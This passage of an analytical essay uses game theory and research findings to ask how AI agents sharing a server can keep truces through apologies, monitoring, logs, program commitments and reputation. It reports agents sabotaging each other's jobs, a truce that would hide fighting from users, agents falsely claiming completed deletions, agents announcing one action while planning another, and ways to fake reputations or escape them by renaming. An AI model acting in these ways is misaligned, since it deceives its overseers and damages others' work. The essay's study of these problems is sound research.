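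In the base game, a striker that is forgiven at once comes out 2 ahead, so its apology must lower its payoff by more than 2. Van Damme's one-round penance does this when δ is above 2/3. The simulation relied on the assumption that players made their payments, but on a server without an enforcer, A would have to do the penance willingly.

The apologies in Anthropic's turf war were text, which an agent can produce in any quantity. Communication does use computing power. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, the most resource-intensive message system nearly doubled the resources that two agents used. But a false apology uses as much computing power as a true one, so that use doesn't help distinguish them. People may feel embarrassed or lose standing when they apologize, and it isn't clear that an agent has anything similar to lose.

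An agent can still give up something valuable in an apology. If A reveals where it hid its scripts, B can delete them, and A loses weapons that an opportunist would want to keep. B should give A less credit for revealing a script that B would soon have found anyway, and A may have hidden another. A can also admit the breach where its own operator will read it. This exposes A to correction, which an agent planning more breaches would want to avoid.

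Whether other concessions are a real loss to an agent depends on whose losses it cares about. If A gives B its place in the queue, A's user waits longer for results. An agent that works hard for its user will treat this delay as a real loss. One that only wants to end the conversation may give up the place as easily as it writes "sorry", so B would learn little from the concession.

### Shelling on a timetable

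The best-known tacit truces relied on actions more than words. On parts of the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches left each other largely alone for weeks at a time. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), and Axelrod used it in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) as an example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same units faced each other day after day, so each could return the other's restraint or retaliate for an attack.

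Commanders suppressed open agreements, especially after the Christmas truce of 1914, but soldiers could still communicate through their fire. Some German guns shelled the same places at the same times with the same number of rounds. One British colonel learned the timetable so well that he would walk towards a spot under fire, knowing that the shelling would stop before he arrived. Snipers aimed at a single point on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it.

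A truce needs a threat of retaliation, but the threat itself looks hostile. One answer is to demonstrate the ability to retaliate harmlessly. A gun crew that hit the same empty patch of ground every evening showed that it could hit what it liked and had chosen not to hit anyone, whereas random misses might have been due to a lack of skill. On a server, A could run its cancelling script at the same minute each night against a dummy job of its own. B would see in the log that the script worked and that A was not using it on B.

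The harmless routine mainly helped each side recognise a breach, because any shell outside the timetable stood out. It did not prove good intentions, since an aggressive unit could have imitated it and then changed its aim when the enemy relaxed. Axelrod recounts a breach in which a salvo landed while British and German soldiers were out of cover. A German climbed onto the parapet and shouted that his side was sorry, that it hoped nobody was hurt, and that the Prussian artillery was to blame. He risked being shot, which made his apology more convincing than the same words shouted from inside the trench.

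The regular shelling also deceived the soldiers' own commanders, who heard gunfire and assumed their men were fighting. AI agents that kept a truce this way could also deceive the people they worked for. The soldiers had a strong excuse, since the truce was saving their lives. An agent that is only protecting its place in a queue can tell its user about the truce.

According to Axelrod, the truces broke down when the British high command ordered frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could fire their guns harmlessly, but they could not fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners from a successful raid and casualties among the raiders from a failed one. Each raid provoked retaliation, and neither side could rely on the other's restraint any longer. A user can put an agent in the same position by telling it to clear the queue by evening and checking that B's jobs are gone.

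## Can monitoring make a promise to stop verifiable?

Raids ended the trench truces because headquarters could check whether soldiers had carried out the raids. Agents that want to keep a truce can check each other's actions in a similar way. If A promises to stop cancelling B's jobs, B needn't judge A's sincerity as long as it can find out whether A has cancelled any since. This verifies only what A has done so far, so an opportunist waiting for the right moment will pass every check until it breaks its promise.

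Any evidence from monitoring can be wrong, and its value depends on who sees it. Monitoring is public when all sides see the same evidence, such as a log that both agents can read, and private when each side sees only its own, such as the error messages on its own machine.

### A shared alarm that sometimes rings by mistake

Suppose a program watches the job queue and posts an alarm where both agents can see it. It gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of rounds when nobody strikes, and the agents fight forever after any alarm. Jobs fail for many reasons, so neither agent can recognise a strike from its own results. The payoffs in the base game are now averages, and the alarm is the only evidence of a strike.

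A truce that nobody breaks then lasts 1/0.05, or 20 rounds on average. To find what it is worth to A at a δ of 0.9, call that value V. Permanent fighting is worth 10. A earns 3 now, and the truce then continues with a probability of 0.95:

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10), so V = 3.45/0.145 ≈ 23.8.

Without false alarms the truce would be worth 30. If A strikes, it gains 2 in this round but raises the chance of an alarm from 0.05 to d, the share of real strikes that the alarm catches. An alarm costs A 23.8 − 10, or 13.8, starting in the next round. A therefore holds if

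0.9 × (d − 0.05) × 13.8 ≥ 2, or d ≥ 0.21.

An alarm that misses almost four strikes in five can still sustain the truce, because A loses much more from an alarm than it gains from a strike. The general condition for a false-alarm rate f is d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f. The table uses this condition with δ = 0.9.

| False alarms per round | Average length of the truce | Value to each agent | Strikes the alarm must catch |
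|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 30 | 11% |
| 1% | 100 rounds | 28.3 | 13% |
| 5% | 20 rounds | 23.8 | 21% |
| 20% | 5 rounds | 17.1 | 51% |

Once an alarm catches enough strikes to deter self-interested agents, making it more sensitive only produces more false alarms. Both agents do better with an alarm that catches 30 per cent of strikes and rings falsely 5 per cent of the time than with one that catches 90 per cent and rings falsely 20 per cent of the time. Less patient agents need a better alarm. At a δ of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it has to catch 77 per cent of strikes.

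### Fighting although nobody cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem for firms in a cartel. When the market price falls, a firm can't tell whether a rival has secretly produced too much or customers are simply buying less. If the firms respond to low prices with a price war, nobody gains by cheating, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough.

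The same is true of A and B. If both know that striking doesn't pay, both can work out that any alarm is probably false. They still have to fight, because if they ignored every alarm they believed to be false, they would ignore all of them, and a real strike would go unpunished.

The agents can at least keep the fights short. Suppose the alarm detects half of all real strikes. At a δ of 0.9, it takes at least four rounds of fighting after each alarm to deter a strike. With four-round fights, an average of 20 peaceful rounds pass between fights, so the agents fight about a sixth of the time even though neither ever cheats. The truce is worth 27.3 to each of them, compared with 23.8 if the first alarm ends it for good. An operator reading the record could easily conclude that one agent kept breaking its word.

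Agents that can talk will also be tempted to call off these fights. This is the renegotiation problem again, and it is worse here because neither side has done anything to be punished for.

### Why private evidence is harder to use

Now suppose each agent has its own alarm, which the other cannot hear, and B's alarm rings. If the truce has been working, B has good reason to think that A held and the alarm was false. A has probably heard nothing and will hold in the next round too, so B does best to hold. But if B always reasons like this, A can strike without being punished. With a shared alarm, B would fight because A had heard it too and was about to fight, but B has no such reason when the alarm is private.

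A real strike creates a similar problem for the striker. When A cancels a job, it doesn't know whether B noticed. A should prepare for a fight if B noticed and go back to holding if B didn't. B may have seen the strike but not know whether A is aware of that. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the mathematical difficulty of such games to this lack of common information.

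Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, give the example of firms that may be secretly cutting prices. A firm with poor sales suspects its rivals, while a firm with normal sales sees no reason to. Similarly, if two agents run on separate machines, a network fault that affects only one of them could make that agent suspect the other, while the other suspects nothing.

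Cooperation is still possible under these conditions. Sugaya (2011) proved that a folk theorem generally holds for private monitoring even if the players exchange no messages, provided that each can receive enough different signals. The proof shows that suitable strategies exist, but two agents meeting on a server might never find them.

### How exchanging reports helps

The agents can solve this problem more easily by exchanging messages. If B writes in a shared log that it lost a job at 14:05, A learns that B noticed the loss, and B knows that A can read the entry. Both can then base their next moves on the shared reports. Matsushima and Kandori constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, and used them to prove folk theorems for games with private evidence.

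But the agents need a reason to report honestly. If reporting a strike starts a fight, B loses by reporting and will keep quiet. If the report entitles B to a round of penance, B earns 5 instead of 3 and may be tempted to invent strikes. One solution is a penalty that doesn't affect the reporting agent. For example, A could leave its half of the queue empty for a few rounds while B kept using the other half. B would have nothing to gain from lying, but every false alarm would leave half the queue idle. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, identifies this kind of waste as a possible result of rewarding honesty when the evidence is imperfect.

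Compte shows that players may reduce the waste by delaying their reports. Suppose B's alarm catches half of A's strikes and rings falsely in 5 per cent of rounds without one, and leave discounting aside. If B reports every round, a strike raises A's chance of a penalty by 0.45, so the penalty must be at least 2/0.45, or about 4.4, to offset the gain of 2 from striking. If A keeps its promise, it is still penalised by mistake in one round in 20 on average, and so loses about 0.22 a round.

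Now suppose B reports every two rounds, and A is penalized only if the alarm rang in both. The chance of this is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if A is honest and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 if it strikes once. The difference is only 0.0225, so the penalty has to rise to about 89. But an honest A now loses an average of 0.0025 × 89, or about 0.22, every two rounds instead of every round, which halves its loss per round. B must not reveal the first round's result early, because if A learned that the alarm had been silent, it could strike in the second round without risk.

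Only very patient agents can use this method. At a δ of 0.9, even permanent fighting leaves an agent only 20 worse off than an undisturbed truce would, so B cannot threaten a loss of 89. Compte shows that two sufficiently patient players can almost always come close to the best shared outcome, and he proves a version of the folk theorem for three or more such players.

### What ceasefires between states suggest

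Most of the evidence on whether monitoring prolongs real truces comes from wars. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied how long peace lasted after interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will break down at each point, given that it has lasted until then, and how each feature of the agreement changes that risk. After controlling for influences such as how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war had been and how strong the two sides were, she found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements.

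Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) review this work and later studies in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*. They report that Fortna's dataset contains 48 ceasefires. The table gives her results for individual provisions, including some from her other publications.

| Provision | What happened to the peace |
|---|---|
| Demilitarised zone | Almost always lasted if troops were at least 2 km apart; broke down in every case with a limited or partial zone |
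| Joint commission of the two sides | Lasted longer |
| Peacekeepers | Lasted longer, but a mission that had already failed once had little effect |
| Guarantee by an outside power | May have lasted longer, but there were few cases |
| Continuing mediation by a third party | More likely to end in another war |
| Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging military information | Too few cases to tell |
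| More specific terms | Lasted longer |
| Formal agreement | Lasted longer than after an informal or tacit one |

The last row is discouraging for tacit truces, although states able to sign a formal agreement may already have had less to fight about. Charap and colleagues, however, cite a study by Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter that expanded the dataset to 188 ceasefires and found that an agreement's overall strength had no effect on how long peace lasted. The study did find an effect for on-site verification and aerial surveillance, so it weakens the case for strong agreements in general more than the case for monitoring.

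None of these researchers could assign monitors at random, which can distort the results in either direction. Suppose 50 truces are hard to keep and 50 are easy. Without monitors, 60 per cent of the hard ones and 20 per cent of the easy ones fail. Monitors reduce these rates to 40 and 10 per cent.

| Where the monitors go | Monitored truces that fail | Unmonitored truces that fail |
|---|---|---|
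| 40 hard and 10 easy | 17 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| 10 hard and 40 easy | 8 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Monitoring looks harmful in the first row because monitors go mostly to the hard cases, and it looks far more effective than it is in the second. According to Charap and colleagues, Fortna found that peacekeepers still prolonged peace after she controlled for how difficult each conflict was. But nobody can directly measure how much two governments want peace, and those that want it most may be the most willing to accept monitors. Agreements also tend to combine several provisions, whose effects are hard to separate with only 48 cases.

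AI developers could avoid the selection problem by running a few hundred copies of the same conflict, giving the agents a shared log in a random half, and comparing how long the truces lasted.

Monitoring can also fail when the violations it detects have no consequences. The Minsk agreements were meant to end the fighting that began in Ukraine in 2014. International monitors recorded violations but had no mandate to say who was responsible, and the agreements included no way to settle disputed incidents and no penalties for breaches. Charap and colleagues count these gaps among the reasons the agreements failed. In the alarm example, d would be high, but a strike would still be worthwhile because nobody would respond to the alarm.

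### Logs, accounts and arbiters

A server can record far more than a battlefield observer can, but the record should come from the system, not from the agents. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week study in February 2026 in which 20 researchers tested agents that had their own email accounts, memory files and virtual machines. In several cases, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, they claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. An agent that says it has removed its scripts may therefore be wrong even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

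The same agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their memory and operating instructions. If A kept its own record of the truce in such a file, B would have no reason to trust it. A tamper-evident log partly solves this problem. Each entry includes a short code computed from its own text and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An agent with root access could still rebuild the whole chain. To expose a rebuilt chain, the system has to regularly copy the latest code to a place where neither agent can write.

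A log also has to show which agent acted. If A, B and C all use one account, the entry for a cancelled job shows only the account's name, and B may retaliate against the wrong agent. Separate accounts fix this as long as no agent can use another's. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents were vulnerable to people impersonating someone else, so a display name in a chat is not enough to identify an agent.

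Agents can still misread an accurate record, as they did in the shared codebases that Mediratta and colleagues studied. An arbiter could settle the resulting disputes, as Boyd and Mathew propose and as joint commissions do after wars. Charap and colleagues argue that a neutral monitor needs its own sources of information, independent of the parties. An arbiter on a server should therefore read the system's log instead of relying on summaries from A and B. It also needs the power to assign responsibility, which the Minsk monitors lacked.

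Who can set this up depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation governs every agent, it can impose separate accounts, a log and an arbiter on all of them. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, they have to negotiate these measures and decide whose log counts. On the open internet, no central authority can impose any of them, so agents may have to rely on private evidence and exchanged reports, which is the hardest case in theory.

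### Detecting a strike or making it impossible

If an administrator removes A's right to cancel B's jobs, it no longer matters how reliably the log records such cancellations. The agents then need to refrain only from the harm they can still do.

Prevention matters most for lockouts, because a log deters them only if someone other than the victim will act on it. So an operator with limited time should first remove the agents' right to revoke one another's access, and rely on the log to deter lesser strikes.

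Permissions cannot remove every conflict. A and B might both be allowed to submit jobs, and either could fill the queue without exceeding its permissions. Limiting how many jobs each may submit would help, but too low a limit would leave part of the server idle. In Anthropic's turf war, any rule about who could change the backend would also have decided whose migration succeeded.

Separate directories and accounts resemble a demilitarised zone, since they keep the two sides from damaging each other by accident as well as on purpose. Fortna's finding that partial zones always failed comes from a handful of wars and may not apply to software, but a similar danger arises if A and B have separate directories and share a temporary folder that both depend on. Either agent could destroy the other's work there, and both might check the folder less often because they believed they were safe.

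### Promises written as programs

Agents could also let each other inspect how they will decide. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his model, each player submits a computer program that plays the game on its behalf and can read the other player's program before choosing.

Suppose A submits a program that holds if the other program's text is identical to its own and strikes otherwise. If B submits the same program, both hold and earn 3. If B submits anything else, A's program strikes and B earns at most 1. Neither can do better by switching programs, so both hold even in a single round, where an ordinary promise would be worthless. A has made a conditional commitment, because it binds itself to hold only if B has done the same.

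The program is fragile because one extra space in B's copy would make both strike. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a program that doesn't depend on matching text. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it holds. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 runs on average because every run has a 5 per cent chance of holding without a further simulation. Each program in the chain then copies that hold, so the two always hold. Against this program, one that always strikes earns an average of 5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it would earn if both held.

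Both designs require that the code B reads is the code that will act for A. Something outside the two players has to guarantee this, such as a server that publishes each program and then runs exactly what it published. The server doesn't have to judge or punish anyone's conduct.

A language model that writes "I will hold as long as B does" has not submitted a program of this kind, because its next action will come from running the model again on a longer prompt. Nothing forces that action to match the sentence. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, agents often announced one action after privately planning another.

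Access to the model itself wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from its instructions, memory, tools and billions of numerical weights. B could instead run a copy of A, much as Oesterheld's program does. But B would need A's current prompt and memory, which A's operator may have good reason to keep private. The copy might also act differently from the original, because the model's outputs vary between runs or because it responds to signs that it is being tested.

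Agents can get closer to the theory by writing a short program and letting it act for them. A and B might each write a script that shares out the queue, publish it and let an administrator's account run it. Each script could leave the other agent's jobs alone as long as the other's published script did the same. B could predict the behavior of 30 lines of code far more reliably than that of a language model.

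In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested language models in games where the models submitted programs that could read one another's code. Some programs cooperated, but deceptive strategies also appeared, so an agent has to study the other's code carefully before relying on it.

A script also commits A only in the situations it covers, and only if A cannot act outside it. If A can still cancel jobs itself, B may lose its work even after checking the whole script and finding nothing wrong.

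## Can reputation keep agents to a truce?

A record of A's strikes protects B only if somebody acts on it. In the earlier examples, B usually had to strike back or at least threaten to. If other agents read the record and stop dealing with A, B doesn't have to do anything. They can do this even when A has locked B out.

For a self-interested agent, reputation deters a breach when

gain from the breach < chance that others learn of it × value of the dealings lost.

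Suppose A is about to part from B for good but will keep sharing another queue with C, on the terms of the base game. Striking B gains A 2. If C hears about it and fights A from the next round on, A earns 1 a round instead of 3, a total discounted loss of 18 at a δ of 0.9. A therefore holds if the chance that C hears is above 2/18, or about 0.11. At a δ of 0.6 the loss is only 3, so the chance must be above 0.67.

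Reputation can deter A even from a lockout that is certain to succeed, if A has enough other partners (Fearon's gunslingers had none). Locking B out permanently gains A 20 at a δ of 0.9, because A then earns 5 in every round instead of 3. C alone can't deter A from that, but three partners like C put 54 at risk, and A keeps the truce if the chance that they all hear about the lockout is above 0.37.

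The threat of being shunned restrains an agent only if it has to strike its partners one at a time. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a theorem by the economists Bernheim and Whinston about a player who plays the same game with several partners at once, all of whom see every move. Extra partners don't make cooperation easier to sustain, because the player gains most by betraying all of them together, so the gain from betrayal grows as fast as the loss from punishment. For example, an agent with root access to a machine that all its partners use could lock them all out at once, leaving no partner able to shun it.

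### A reputation for hitting back

A victim can also have a reputation to protect. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) studied a monopolist that faces a series of rivals, each deciding whether to enter its market. The monopolist loses money by fighting a rival. If everyone knows this and the number of rivals is fixed, then by backward induction the monopolist gives way to all of them. But if the rivals see a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting, even one that doesn't will fight early on to maintain that belief, and most rivals stay out. In one example, the rivals initially see a 1 in 10 chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting, and a rival that enters breaks even on average if the monopolist is equally likely to fight or give way. All but the last three rivals then stay out, however many there are.

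An audience can make B's threat to punish A more believable, because if B forgives a breach to avoid a fight, C and D learn that B gives way. B may therefore do better to punish A even at a loss. The same motive can prolong a feud. Kreps and Wilson find that when each side doubts the other's toughness, both may fight in the hope of outlasting the other, even though both will almost certainly lose by it in the short run. Two agents in that position might accept a truce more easily in private than in a log that every other agent can read.

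### How strangers can enforce a truce

In a large market, an agent may seldom meet the same partner twice. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, shows that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even then, with each member knowing only what has happened to it personally. Cooperation is enforced by contagion, in which no agent strikes until it has been struck, and then it strikes everyone it meets. If A strikes B, B strikes its next partner, who also becomes a striker, and eventually A is struck in return. Among 1,000 agents paired at random, about 64 per cent would be striking after ten rounds and 98 per cent after twelve.

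Contagion punishes everyone for one agent's breach, and in its simplest form one accident is enough to start it. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that such arrangements survive small amounts of noise with suitable changes, such as restarting cooperation from time to time.

Truces do not survive a few members that always strike. Wolitzky describes his work with Takuo Sugaya on large anonymous populations in which each member has a small, independent chance of being such a striker. Cooperation collapses however patient the others are. A large population always contains some strikers, and one more hardly changes how everyone else behaves, so a self-interested member loses little by joining them. On a server, an agent with a forgotten script that keeps attacking could have the same effect.

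Gossip can keep agents to a truce even when the same two rarely meet again, a case where recognising one's partners isn't enough. When partners tell each other about everyone else's standing, enough information spreads to hold each agent accountable for its conduct.

### Why a count of strikes is not enough

Biologists call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) sums it up as "I help you and somebody else helps me". The model in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) doesn't require the same two individuals to meet again. Each individual has an image score that rises when it helps somebody and falls when it refuses, and others help those with good scores.

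For agents on a server, the equivalent would be a public count of each agent's strikes. If A strikes B without cause and C strikes A as punishment, C's count also goes up, which gives D a reason to strike C.

No penalty fixes this in the base game. C gains 2 by striking an agent that holds (5 instead of 3), but only 1 by striking an agent that also strikes (1 instead of 0). A mark on C's record must therefore lower its future earnings by at least 2 to keep it from striking peaceful agents, but by at most 1 to leave it willing to fight an agent with a bad record. Wolitzky reports that, in games like this one, records of each player's own acts cannot support cooperation in any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player would lose by departing from it.

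*A tale of two defectors* similarly concludes that, under evolution, image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once individuals make errors. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard*, find an exception when each individual's social network changes over time. A stable mixture of helpers who look at scores and helpers who ignore them can then keep defectors out.

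The usual fix is to judge a strike by its target's standing, as contrite tit-for-tat does between two players. In 2004 the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined thousands of combinations of simple rules for judging and acting, and found eight, known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable at a high level. All eight judge an agent in good standing the same way, except when it spares an agent in bad standing.

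| What C does | Target in good standing | Target in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| **C holds** | C stays in good standing | Depends on the rule |
| **C strikes** | C loses its good standing | C stays in good standing |

These rules need a richer record, and everyone has to read it the same way. If D never heard that A struck B, it will think C struck A without cause. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues in which the leading eight can lose their stability when observers have different information. A log that every agent can read would reduce these disagreements.

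Agents can avoid this problem if they can refuse to deal with each other. Suppose C can decline to share a queue with A, and each then earns 2 elsewhere. Sharing with an agent that holds is worth 3, so C has no reason to refuse an agent it expects to hold, and nobody has to ask whether a refusal was justified. Only strikes count against an agent, and Wolitzky reports that simple records are then enough. Reputation is therefore most promising where agents choose their partners, which two agents put on one server by different teams usually cannot do.

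### When a new name costs nothing

AI agents enter a market "with no reputation to lose", as Anthropic puts it, and their operators can copy or repurpose them at will. An operator can also wipe an agent's memory or restart it under another name, so an agent that has just broken a truce can come back as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed the same problem among people on the early internet. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can strike, change its name and strike again. In their solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by holding while established members strike them. In the base game, a renamed striker loses as much from one round of dues as from one round of penance, so striking and renaming brings no net gain when δ is at least 2/3. But honest newcomers have to go through this round too, because nobody can tell them from culprits.

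Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better than dues in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. Dues waste more when members leave sooner. In their version of the game, dues lower the average payoff by about 5 per cent if a tenth of the members leave each round, and about 14 per cent if a quarter do. An agent started for a single short job would be a newcomer for much of its existence. Entry fees could replace dues, but a fee high enough to deter the richest members may keep the poorest out.

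A good reputation can also make a breach more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a service provider whose reputation brings it more business and therefore more to steal. Suppose it earns a 5 per cent fee on the money it handles, could run off with half of that money, and would have to spend 100 to start again. When it handles 100, theft brings 45 more than honest work, which doesn't cover the expense of starting again. When it handles 1,000, theft brings 450 more, which does. But by then the provider also has more future business to lose, so whether theft pays depends on how quickly it could rebuild. A deposit that it forfeits after a breach reduces the temptation, though tying up the money makes honest work less profitable. Similarly, an agent that has long kept its truces on a server might be given administrator rights, which would let it do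 the most damage.

### Whose reputation is it?

A reputation could belong to the instance (one running agent), to the model or to the operator.

| Reputation belongs to | What it helps to predict | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | This agent's conduct in its present task | Restart it under a new name |
| Model | Habits that come from training | Switch to another model |
| Operator | Instructions, permissions and supervision | Register as several operators |

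Knowing which model an agent runs on helps predict, before its first move, how likely a truce is. In Anthropic's turf war, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 had very different truce rates. Anthropic adds that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, and that agents alike in all three act very similarly.

The conduct of one copy of a model is therefore evidence about the other copies, and that evidence is stronger the more they have in common. Suppose B thinks any given agent has a 30 per cent chance of being an opportunist, then learns that one copy of a model is one. If B thinks a second copy is 80 per cent likely to share the first one's disposition, and otherwise keeps its original estimate, the chance that the second is an opportunist becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86 per cent. If the second copy works for another operator under different instructions, and B thinks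 a shared disposition is only 20 per cent likely, the chance is 44 per cent. Copies can also judge other agents in similar ways, so favourable reports from ten copies of one model may be worth little more than a report from one.

The model's name is a much weaker deterrent. Suppose 1,000 copies share one record, and a breach loses them a total of 18 in future dealings. The copy that struck bears only 0.018 of this and keeps its whole gain of 2. The developer has more reason to care, since it sells all the copies and can retrain the model. A separate record for each instance would put the whole loss on the copy that struck, but this would deter it only if it lasts long enough to suffer the loss and knows that it has a record. An agent without memory knows that it has a record only if someone says so in the prompt.

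The main reputation record is probably best attached to the operator, with the model and its version noted beside it. The operator outlasts its agents, writes their instructions, and loses business if others refuse to deal with them. Reid and colleagues recommend tying every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. Identifying the operator is less useful inside a single organisation. The Mythos 5 agents that fought over a shared directory all worked for Anthropic, so the operator's name would not have distinguished attackers from victims.

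### What language models do with a reputation

Vallinder and Hughes studied cooperation among language models in 2024, but gave their agents central access to information about one another's dealings. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced that access with gossip. In their main game, one agent can accept a loss to give another a larger gain, and no pair meets twice. The recipient then posts a public comment about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, giving can be worthwhile if δ is at least the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

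Without comments, six of the eight models never gave anything, and the other two gave 8 and 36 per cent of the time. With comments, the models gave 60 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers also added two agents that never gave, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than this pair. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the comments with ones and zeros and didn't establish which was good.

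Even with gossip through comments, the reasoning models mostly refused to give when the agents knew which round was the last. A reputation is of little use to an agent when everyone stops interacting at the same time.

*CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation produced significantly less cooperation among language models than repeated play with the same partner. Richer histories did slightly worse than simple ones, although rules of standing depend on such detail. The agents even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. This is the opposite of distrusting newcomers until they have proved themselves, and it would reward an agent for discarding even a good reputation. *SODE* (2026), by contrast, found that models cooperated more with partners of high reputation, and that reasoning models distinguished more sharply between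 partners with good and bad reputations.

The difference may be partly due to what the agents read. Comments in Zhu and colleagues' game included a judgement, whereas an agent reading a list of past moves has to work out whether a defection was justified. The agents in that game also kept one identity throughout, so the high rates of giving show what gossip can do when agents can't escape a bad reputation by changing identity.

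### Identifiers for agents

ERC-8004, a proposed standard that has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, is one attempt to give agents lasting names. *AgentValve* (2026) describes the standard's three registries, which hold agents' identities, feedback about them and requests for independent checks of their work. Anyone can register an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation, and that this cost $0.0027 on one network and $0.055 on Ethereum. It also found widespread Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, on all three networks it examined.

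Better scoring gives only limited protection against Sybil attacks, in which one party operates many false identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises two results from computer science. The first is that no system can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic assumptions unless a central authority vouches for identities. The second is that no score that treats all identities symmetrically can withstand these attacks, though some scores that treat identities differently can.

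A reputation score can resist fake reports by starting from the agents that the enquirer already trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by following chains of real payments outwards from a buyer's own trusted network. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20 per cent of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method. Agent B could likewise give most weight to reports from agents with which it has kept a truce. It would then disregard fake agents that vouch only for one another, but it would also disregard honest strangers.

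An identifier also has to show which model and operator are behind it. Biometric checks can establish that a person is unique, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that they don't transfer to agents, which anyone can duplicate at almost no cost. It suggests using model fingerprints, operator statements or deposits instead. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity that includes fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour, partly because operators can evade a reputation by swapping the model behind it. Fingerprints could expose such a swap, but they could not show whether two identical agents have the same operator.

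Friedman and Resnick's proposal could fill that gap if operators used it. They suggest a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which a trusted intermediary grants to each person only once in each arena. With a cryptographic method called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify a pseudonym without seeing it. Other members then know that the holder has only one certified name in that arena, but not who the holder is. They distrust anyone without a certificate. A company that broke truces under its certified name would have to found another company to get a new name, which takes far longer than restarting an agent. On a server owned by one organisation, the administrator who creates the accounts can simply give each team a single lasting name.
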